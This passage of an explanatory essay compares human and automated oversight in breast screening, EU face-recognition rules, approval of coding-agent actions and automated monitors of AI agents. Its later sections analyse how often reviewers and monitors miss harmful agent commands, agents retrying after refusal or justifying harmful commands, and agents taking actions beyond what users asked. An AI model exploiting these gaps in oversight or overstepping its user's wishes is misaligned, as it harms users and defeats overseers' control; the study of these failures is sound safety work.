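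Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. Normal images may be easier to read, or the tag may have made radiologists hurry. The study could not measure reading times without the AI, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

### An AI in place of the second reader

A more direct test of substitution replaces one of the two radiologists with software. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI all assessed the same women. The radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference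 to 9 percent more.

Newer British studies reach similar results by simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* applied Google's system to 115,973 old mammograms. In the simulation, replacing the second reader with the system increased detection by 17.7 percent and reduced reading time by 32 percent. The researchers then ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the system's threshold for suspicion. A badly set threshold would affect every examination at once, not just the batch read by one tired radiologist.

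*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* adds the arbitration step. Researchers used records of 50,000 women and asked 22 readers to arbitrate 8,732 cases. With the AI as second reader, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) were no more than 5 percentage points worse than with two people. Arbitrators removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers appeared between screenings or at the next one, so arbitration lost part of the AI's potential benefit.

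None of these comparisons tests whether radiologists read differently without a second human reader. The first readers in the old records knew that another person would read the same images, and the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD had both a colleague and an AI reading them too. A radiologist who knows there is no second human reader might read more carefully, or might relax because the software rarely misses anything.

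### When the suggestion is wrong

Average results can hide what happens when the software errs. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

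When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 percent and the most experienced 46 percent. These figures compare images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, rather than reading with and without a suggestion, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Still, the drop is very large, and a similar experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a 72 percent chance of a wrong diagnosis after a wrong suggestion, with no significant difference by experience.

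These experiments are compatible with MASAI. In an invented example, software flags 85 percent of cancers. A radiologist working alone finds 80 percent of the cancers the software would flag and 50 percent of those it would miss, or 75.5 percent overall. When shown the software's output, the same radiologist finds 90 percent of the flagged cancers but only 30 percent of the others, or 81 percent overall. Detection improves even though the radiologist has become much worse at catching the software's misses. A hospital would reasonably accept this trade, but someone who employs the radiologist specifically to catch those misses should not.

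### Whether the remaining reader stays independent

Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in MASAI because the false-alarm rate did not rise. But a stable false-alarm rate rules out only bias towards suspicion, and cannot show whether radiologists are wrongly dismissing cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, two radiologists assessed mammograms and then saw the AI's information. They changed their verdict from clear to suspicious 6 times, and from suspicious to clear 168 times. Among images they had first placed in the middle of the scale, 161 changes were towards clear, and 54 of those involved women who had cancer. The set evidently contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, but the experiment shows that radiologists can abandon correct suspicions after seeing the AI's information.

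Interval cancers are the better test, and MASAI's total is reassuring. It would be more informative to compare the number among women with low scores with the number among similar women whose images two people had read without a score. To make that comparison, researchers would have to run the software on the second group's stored images.

Radiologists in MASAI recalled only 39 percent of the women in the highest-scoring 1 percent, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, so they clearly used their own judgment. But the improvement in detection grew from 20 percent in the first 80,000 women to 29 percent in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the software more. Greater trust could also make them less likely to question a low score. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could develop over time.

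Hiding the score would not make the errors fully independent either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the Transpara version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87 percent of cancers found at screening but to only 45 percent of interval cancers. If any lower score counts as a miss and human readers find 74 percent of cancers, as the ordinary readers in MASAI did, the software misses 24 percent of all cancers and 55 percent of those the humans missed. The formula for dependence then gives an r of about 0.4, not far below what nuclear engineers call high dependence. Much of this dependence must come from tumours that neither people nor software could have seen at the time. The software still picked out nearly half of the cancers that people had missed, so it can be a valuable second check.

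A practical compromise is to control when radiologists see the AI's output. PRAIM shows its safety-net alert only after the radiologist has given a verdict, so the alert can't influence the first look. MASAI also holds back its marks until then, but it shows its scores beforehand, as PRAIM does with its normal tag. A programme could hide these too until the first verdict, but it would then lose the shift in threshold that MASAI's designers wanted, and the shorter reading times if those depend on the tag.

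### From still images to live machines

Most live supervision lacks the conditions that produce these good results. A mammogram does not change while the radiologist looks at it, and a doubtful case can wait for a meeting. The operator in Tempe had seconds to react, and nobody else could have decided whether she or the car was right. Screening programmes also know roughly how common cancer is, so they can calibrate software and choose which images need two readers. Nobody knows a new machine's failure rate as confidently, or whether its next failure will resemble the earlier ones.

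Follow-up is just as important. If a woman is diagnosed with an interval cancer, one found between screenings, doctors can go back to her earlier image and check whether the programme missed it. There is often no such record to check when a pilot or a safety driver overlooks a fault that does no harm.

Radiologists who read every image also keep practising the skill they need when the software fails. Sorting examinations by score could weaken that advantage. At the reading speed Lång and colleagues assume, about 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist who read only examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours. That is much closer to watching a reliable machine than to ordinary screening.

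## The European rule that two people must confirm a face match

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require two people to confirm some face recognition matches before anyone acts on them, whereas breast screening programmes decide for themselves how many people read an image. The rule, in Article 14, covers *remote biometric identification*, software that identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing faces from a camera with a database. Such software is among the "high-risk" systems on which the Act places many of its duties.

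### What Article 14 requires

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias;
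- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The item on automation bias requires only awareness, which may not achieve much. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions had no reliable effect on their errors.

For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5 adds that the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Each must have the skills, training and authority for the job. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with a passport photo.

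When the system produces a false match, either reviewer can stop it by refusing to confirm it. Either can also block a correct match this way. If the system misses a wanted person, the reviewers have no match to check.

The two-person requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though the rest of Article 14 still applies. Police and border authorities have some of the strongest reasons to search for faces, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. If many governments use the exemption, the rule may mainly bind private users, such as a stadium looking for banned fans.

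The National Law Review reports that the 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July and also delayed the rule's starting date for this class of system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the areas affected. There is therefore no record yet of how the rule works in practice. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes two sets of draft Commission guidelines from the same period, but they cover transparency and how to classify high-risk systems, not how to verify a match.

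### Examiners, pairs and algorithms

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) made the best-known comparison of one judge with two in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. They gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The professionals had three months and could use their usual tools.

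The researchers measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen same-person pair higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Judge | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Student | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiner | 0.76 |
| Super-recogniser (untrained person with exceptional ability) | 0.83 |
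| Facial reviewer (trained for faster, less rigorous comparisons) | 0.87 |
| Forensic facial examiner | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm | 0.96 |
| Two super-recognisers | 0.98 |
| Four facial examiners | 1.0 |
| One facial examiner and the best algorithm | 1.0 |

The researchers combined judges by averaging their ratings for each pair of photographs, after converting the algorithm's similarity scores to the human scale. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was significantly more accurate than two examiners combined.

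The best algorithm was slightly more accurate than the typical examiner, which could explain part of this result. An older algorithm gives better evidence that independence matters. It scored only 0.76 alone, but adding it to an examiner helped about as much as adding a second examiner. Its mistakes probably resembled the first examiner's less than another examiner's would. An even weaker algorithm, which scored 0.68, did not help at all, so a partner needs some accuracy as well as different mistakes.

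The test was small, with only 12 same-person and 8 different-person pairs. Comparing each same-person pair with each different-person pair gives 96 comparisons, and an AUC of 0.93 means getting about seven of them wrong. A perfect median on such a test does not show that an examiner and an algorithm would be nearly infallible on real cases.

A second judge doesn't always help. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, reanalysed this test and an earlier one in which 73 people judged 84 pairs of faces. Averaging two judges' ratings worked best when the judges were similarly accurate. In the earlier test, the algorithm scored 0.947, and people who scored up to about 0.09 lower could still improve the combined result. Averaging each person's ratings with the algorithm's raised the mean score to 0.962, but about a quarter of these pairings did worse than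 the algorithm alone.

These results do not apply directly to the European rule, which requires two confirmations rather than an average. If one reviewer scores a match +3 and the other scores it −1, the average of +1 still favours a match, but the rule would block it. As long as the first reviewer stays as careful as before, a poor second reviewer cannot let through a false match that the first would have rejected, but can block correct matches.

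Experiments with human pairs also show limits. Dowsett and Burton found that pairs were better than individuals at matching faces. But according to *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), the pairs did no better than their better member, or did worse than they could have if the two members' errors had been independent. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports further gains from combining team members' decisions statistically. Some of the benefit may not require another person, since *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* finds that combining one observer's repeated decisions also improves accuracy.

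### Knowing what the machine concluded

In most of these comparisons, the people had not seen the algorithm's result, but a reviewer under Article 14 sees a face because the system has already proposed it as a match.

Howard and colleagues tested the effect of such a proposal on 343 volunteers, who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people" and believed the label came from either a computer or another person. The labels were equally likely to be right or wrong.

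Volunteers wrongly accepted 19 percent of the different-person pairs when they saw no label and 25 percent when they saw the label "same person". Their ability to tell the faces apart did not change significantly, so the label seems to have made them more willing to say "same" rather than less attentive. Labels from a person and from a computer had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than a computer's.

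These rates allow a rough estimate of what a second reviewer would add. The last two rows of the table are calculations, not experimental results, and r is the correlation between the two reviewers' decisions.

| Arrangement | False matches confirmed | Correct matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One volunteer, no label | 19% | 70% |
| One volunteer, told "same person" | 25% | 72% |
| Two volunteers, told "same person", r = 0 | 6% | 52% |
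| Two volunteers, told "same person", r = 1/2 | 16% | 62% |

If two volunteers made errors independently, together they would confirm a quarter as many false matches as one volunteer, even with the misleading label. They would also block nearly half of the correct matches. That may be acceptable if a false match could lead to an accusation and blocking a correct one only means looking for more evidence. Trained reviewers with better images should make fewer errors of both kinds.

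Seeing an automated system's verdict can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. They recorded an answer, saw a simulated system's verdict and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

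The system's verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, still well below the system's own, so participants had evidently overruled many correct verdicts. The system made six errors, which gave the 129 participants 774 chances to resist a wrong verdict. On 138 of these occasions, they switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one. They did so 33 percent of the time when they had called their first answer a guess, but only 7 percent of the time when they had been definite. The faces had already disappeared, so participants could not look again, as a real reviewer usually could.

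People may follow the system more when the images are poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's decision influenced people more when the faces were masked. Blurred security camera images might have a similar effect on both reviewers.

### What "separately" has to mean

Article 14 does not define "separately". Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that the two people may come from different organisations and that one of them may be operating the system. It adds that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically.

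A log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second knew the first one's answer. A human verdict influenced Howard's volunteers as much as a computer's did, so the system should hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided. It should also hide the similarity score from both reviewers, because a false match with an unusually high score could mislead them both.

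People who answer before they see the score can still change their answer afterwards, as Hua's participants did, so the two checks stay independent only if the first answers are final. A third person could then resolve disagreements, as in breast screening, although a match would still need two confirmations.

Both reviewers still know that the system selected the candidate. The faces are also hard to tell apart, because the system selects people who look alike. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers. If it searches a database of a million people for someone who is not in it, it will produce one false match on average, with someone who looks very similar. Howard and colleagues point out that the same facial features may mislead both people and algorithms, which would make some of the system's errors hard for people to detect.

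*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* describes a test modelled on the work of passport officers, who check lists of candidates that software has selected. Students scored 46 percent, forensic examiners 69 percent and super-recognisers 76 percent. Having two reviewers work separately would not make such candidates easier to judge.

The second reviewer's check would be more independent if it used different evidence, such as another photograph of the candidate or information about where that person was at the time. Article 14 seems to permit this, since paragraph 5 requires people to verify the identification but does not require them to do so by comparing the same two faces.

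An organisation could also measure how independent its reviewers are by planting false matches among the real ones. If each reviewer confirms 10 percent of the planted matches and both confirm the same 1 percent, their errors are close to independent. If both confirm the same 8 percent, the second reviewer adds little. The planted matches would have to be convincing look-alikes, which the organisation could find with the recognition software. Reviewing them would also give reviewers regular practice in rejecting proposed matches, which matters if the system is usually right.

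Independent checks may conflict with the wish to avoid delay. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often after seeing a face for two seconds than after ten. Time pressure did not make people significantly more likely to accept the system's errors, but the study included only two errors at each viewing time and could easily have missed such an effect.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

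Ben Green raised a broader objection in his 2022 paper "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms". He examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors reliably, which people generally cannot do. Such a policy can make a flawed system look safe enough to use and shift the blame for a bad decision from the agency that bought the system to the employee who approved its output. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, with both open to public review.

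The face-matching experiments support Green's premise about individuals. Hua's participants accepted the system's errors and overruled its correct verdicts. But Green's conclusion follows less easily when two people can each block a match, because even fairly unreliable reviewers can stop many false matches if their errors are independent enough.

A defender of Article 14 could also reply that the Act does not rely on human oversight alone. Paragraph 2 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management, are applied. Without oversight, those risks would have no human check. This reply is convincing if authorities enforce the other requirements, but the promise of a human check could still make a doubtful system easier to approve, as Green fears.

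The rule's effect therefore depends largely on what counts as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that two trained people had approved every match, even if the second always copied the first. Testing the reviewers with planted false matches would provide evidence closer to what Green wants, and organisations could start before the rule takes effect in December 2027.

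## One person approving the actions of an AI agent

The reviewers that Article 14 requires will judge one proposed face match at a time, but a programmer working with an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of proposed actions a day, usually alone. An *agent* here is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages as well as write text. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and most of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from their work.

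### How the approval works

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has the most published data. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its default settings required approval for every change to a file and every command to the computer's operating system. Under those settings, a session goes roughly like this:

1. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug.
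2. The agent reads the relevant files, which needs no approval, and chooses an action.
3. If the action is a command or an edit, the program pauses and displays it.
4. The user approves the action once, approves it along with similar actions in future, or refuses.
5. The agent carries out an approved action, reads the result and chooses the next one. After a refusal, it usually looks for another way to do the task.

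Users can also approve actions in bulk, by writing a rule that allows a whole class of commands or by switching approval requests off. The agent then performs those actions without waiting for the user to agree, so the user has to notice any problem while the agent is working and interrupt it. With or without approval requests, this is a single-monitor design unless a colleague or another program also checks the work.

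### What the approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of approval requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent. It also reports that 62 percent of users had at some point switched requests off or told the program not to ask again about a command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests off. Both posts rely on the company's figures about its own product and promote an automated check that replaces the requests.

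Habits also differ with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions were more common among experienced users too. People with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced people in about 9 percent. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

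Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the settings alone would explain some of the rise in interruptions, because a user who has switched off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one and has to interrupt instead. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that experienced users stay involved, but not that they would catch a dangerous command.

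The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The approval data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

A high approval rate does not by itself show inattention. If one request in 5,000 is harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes approves 99.98 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do sometimes object, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than increasing trust in the agent.

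Response times would be better evidence, since a user who approves a long command in half a second cannot have read it. The most direct test is to plant requests that users should refuse and count how many they refuse.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the program replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused.

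Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. This looks like a vigilance decrement, although some of the drop could reflect differences between people. Anthropic does not report whether the planted command was placed at random, and the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved fastest.

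An approval step can evidently let through a majority of dangerous commands. Users working on real projects may do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. But the testers knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic's automated check, a separate model that reviews each action, blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

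Smaller studies also suggest that users often approve without reading. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

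### Faults in plausible work

An agent can also do harm by writing faulty code that looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that the automatic checks detected in two, and made an error that they did not detect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

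Participants found and fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice in delegating work to an agent does not seem to teach people how to check that work.

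Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. More careful checking probably explains part of this difference, but repairing an error also takes time. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing, so counting keystrokes or clicks would be a poor way to measure oversight.

A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors when the previous task had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the silent error. Only 18 people contributed to this comparison, so it is weak evidence. Four of the six tasks contained an error, far more than a user of a good agent would expect. If programmers, like people searching for weapons or tumours, miss more when targets are rare, they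 probably miss more errors in ordinary work.

People also have trouble checking agents that browse the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants working with the agent reached a wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and three users noticed.

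In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries accompanied different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In the third study, a new interface based on the list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

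### Twice the output, less human review

At software companies, a programmer usually submits changes as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the changes become part of the product. If the programmer has used an agent, the colleague is the second person in a sequential check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process at an unnamed software company with 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year.

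| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one other person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The percentages and the growth in volume together suggest that reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no colleague reviewed rose roughly ninefold. For about a third of pull requests, the programmer who had used the agent was now the only person checking them.

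This does not show that reviewers became careless, because someone can read code closely and approve it without comment. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through automated review and approval. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging.

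The volume of code therefore seems to matter more than whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI software projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

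The share of changes the company later had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss errors that nobody has noticed, such as the silent ones in Dissanayake's experiment. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

### What a second reviewer would add

Suppose an agent makes 300 requests each working day and one in 5,000 is harmful. A harmful request then appears about every 17 working days. If the reviewer misses 30 percent of harmful requests, one gets through about every 56 working days.

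A second reviewer with the same miss rate extends this to 185 days if their misses are independent. Under the nuclear engineers' formula for high dependence, the second reviewer misses 65 percent of what the first missed. Together they then miss 19.5 percent of harmful requests, so one gets through about every 85 days.

The 30 percent is an invented figure, and the experiments found much higher miss rates. The table repeats the calculation with two of those rates. Dissanayake's participants looked for coding errors rather than dangerous commands, so the row based on their results is only a rough guide.

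| Miss rate of each reviewer | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (invented) | 56 days | 185 days | 85 days |
| 61% (Dissanayake and colleagues, silent errors) | 28 days | 45 days | 34 days |
| 86% (Anthropic, planted commands) | 19 days | 22 days | 21 days |

If the two reviewers' misses are independent, adding the second reviewer more than triples the interval at a miss rate of 30 percent but adds only about three days at 86 percent. Getting the first person to read the requests would help far more. If that lowered their miss rate from 86 to 30 percent, the interval would grow from 19 days to 56 without a second reviewer.

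At ten seconds per request, a reviewer spends 50 minutes a day reading, or about 14 hours for each harmful request that appears. With a miss rate of 30 percent, this comes to 20 hours per harmful request caught. A second, independent reviewer spends the same time but catches only 70 percent of the harmful requests the first missed, or 21 percent of the total, so each additional catch takes 66 hours. Under high dependence, it takes 132 hours. That time may be worth spending to protect a customer database, but not to protect a file that the user can restore in a minute.

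### Where the older evidence applies

Approving an agent's actions resembles the tasks in earlier experiments on vigilance and rare targets. Harmful requests are rare, the agent is usually right and the same decision recurs. In the flight simulator, people became complacent only when they had other work to do, and users of agents often have other work too. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues watched YouTube while a coding agent worked, and participants in the aquarium study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later.

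An agent that needs approval waits for it, so the user, like a radiologist and unlike the operator in Tempe, can take as long as necessary. But the work stops in the meantime, which gives the user a reason to hurry. Once the user turns off approval requests, the agent can delete a file before anyone has read the command.

Reviewers also have to understand the request, which may leave out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the paper's 290 reports. Being more alert does not help a reviewer who sees only the command, and a second reviewer who sees the same command will probably make the same mistake. Opening the file would help either of them.

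An agent can also give a persuasive reason for a harmful command, which is a less familiar problem than a faulty gauge giving a pilot a wrong number. Anthropic therefore hides the agent's explanations from its automated check. In its tests, including the agent's messages and the results of its actions in the check's input made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

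Human reviewers usually see the agent's explanations, and two people who read the same one share a source of error. A second reviewer could instead see only the user's original instruction and the proposed action, much as a second nurse can work from the doctor's order. Without the explanation, though, some legitimate commands would be harder to understand, and the reviewer would probably refuse more of them.

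Agents also try again after a refusal. If a reviewer misses 30 percent of harmful requests and the agent follows a refused request with an equally harmful one, the chance that the reviewer approves one of the two is 51 percent, assuming independent misses. In practice, the chance is probably lower, because the first refusal should make the reviewer more suspicious and the second request is often less harmful.

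### Approving every step or only the exceptions

In *monitoring by exception*, most actions go ahead automatically and a person reviews only those that a rule or another program flags. Anthropic moved towards this arrangement in August 2026, when it made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. When the check blocks an action it classifies as dangerous, the agent usually has to find another way, but Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

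The main argument for this approach is that people have limited attention and should focus it where a mistake would matter most. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. If the same share applied to the 300 daily requests, and all the harmful ones were irreversible, a reviewer could look at two or three requests a day, of which one in 40 would be harmful instead of one in 5,000. The reviewer would have time to investigate each request and see harmful ones often enough to keep expecting them.

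Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits if customers can run its agents longer without interruption, but the test with planted commands supports its argument.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, and the comparison leaves out sessions that were never flagged, so the difference may have causes other than the mode.

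The person sees only the actions that the filter flags, so they cannot catch what it misses. In an early evaluation, Anthropic's filter missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. The company wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the filter is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

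The case for step-by-step approval depends on such careful reviewers. They can stop an action before it does damage, including damage that the filter's designers did not foresee. They also follow the work, which should make it easier to take over when the agent fails. But one person Dissanayake's team interviewed said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

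Defenders of step-by-step approval could add that Anthropic's test shows only that a particular kind of request failed. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether an action can be undone and giving stronger warnings when it can't. Users could also approve a plan first, since they seem to examine plans more closely than single commands, but this doesn't protect them if the agent departs from the plan.

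Both sides therefore have reason to want fewer and clearer requests, but reducing the number may not be enough. Early in a session, Anthropic's testers already approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Fatigue can explain why the share they refused later fell from 17 to 5 percent, but not why it started so low. A fairer test of monitoring by exception would measure how many harmful requests reviewers refuse when they get few requests overall and are told why each one needs attention.

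## Several monitors on AI agents at the developers

The companies that build AI agents also run them in large numbers, to train and test new models and to write code. People could not review every run, so an automated monitor, often another language model, checks each one first. It examines the agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the text a model produces while working out what to do), or both, and flags the runs that look wrong. A person then reviews the flagged runs.

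As in monitoring by exception, the person sees only the flagged cases and cannot make up for the monitor's misses.

### A thousand flags a day

Suppose a developer's agents make a million runs a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A reviewer then receives about 1,009 flags a day, 9 of which are for harmful runs.

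Harmful runs are almost 900 times as common among the flagged runs as in the traffic as a whole, but still only one flag in 112 is real. If the reviewer misses 30 percent of the real flags, as people did at about this prevalence in Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's search experiment, the two layers catch 6.3 of the 10 harmful runs. The monitor misses one and the reviewer misses 2.7. Like an air traffic controller, the reviewer also learns from experience that most alarms are harmless.

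The table shows what happens if the developer adds a second monitor with the same error rates as the first. Here r is the correlation between the two monitors' misses and also between their false alarms. The last column uses the miss rates from the search experiment, which were 30 percent when real flags are rare and 7 percent when they are common.

| Arrangement | Flags a day | Real flags | Harmful runs the reviewer catches |
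|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,009 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Either monitor can flag, r = 0 | 2,009 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Either monitor can flag, r = 1/2 | 1,509 | 9.45 | 6.6 |
| Both must flag, r = 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Both must flag, r = 1/2 | 509 | 8.55 | 6.0 |

Requiring both monitors to agree discards some correct flags. But if their false alarms are independent, the reviewer gets a short list of mostly real cases and catches more of them than with a single monitor. If the false alarms have a correlation of 1/2, about 500 remain and the arrangement does worse than a single monitor. Some correlation seems likely, because both monitors will tend to flag runs that are strange but harmless.

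If a second person read the same 1,009 flags and the two people's misses were independent, this would help more than a second monitor and raise the total to 8.2. If their misses were highly dependent, the total would be 7.2. At two minutes per flag, however, each person would need 34 hours to read one day's flags.

Two minutes may be far too little. Three researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts from an attack by OpenAI's agents (described below) for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers had only six days on site, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI. Reconstructing a complicated attack takes longer than deciding whether one flag is real, but the reviewer in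 the example would receive nearly as many runs every day.

### Single actions and whole sequences

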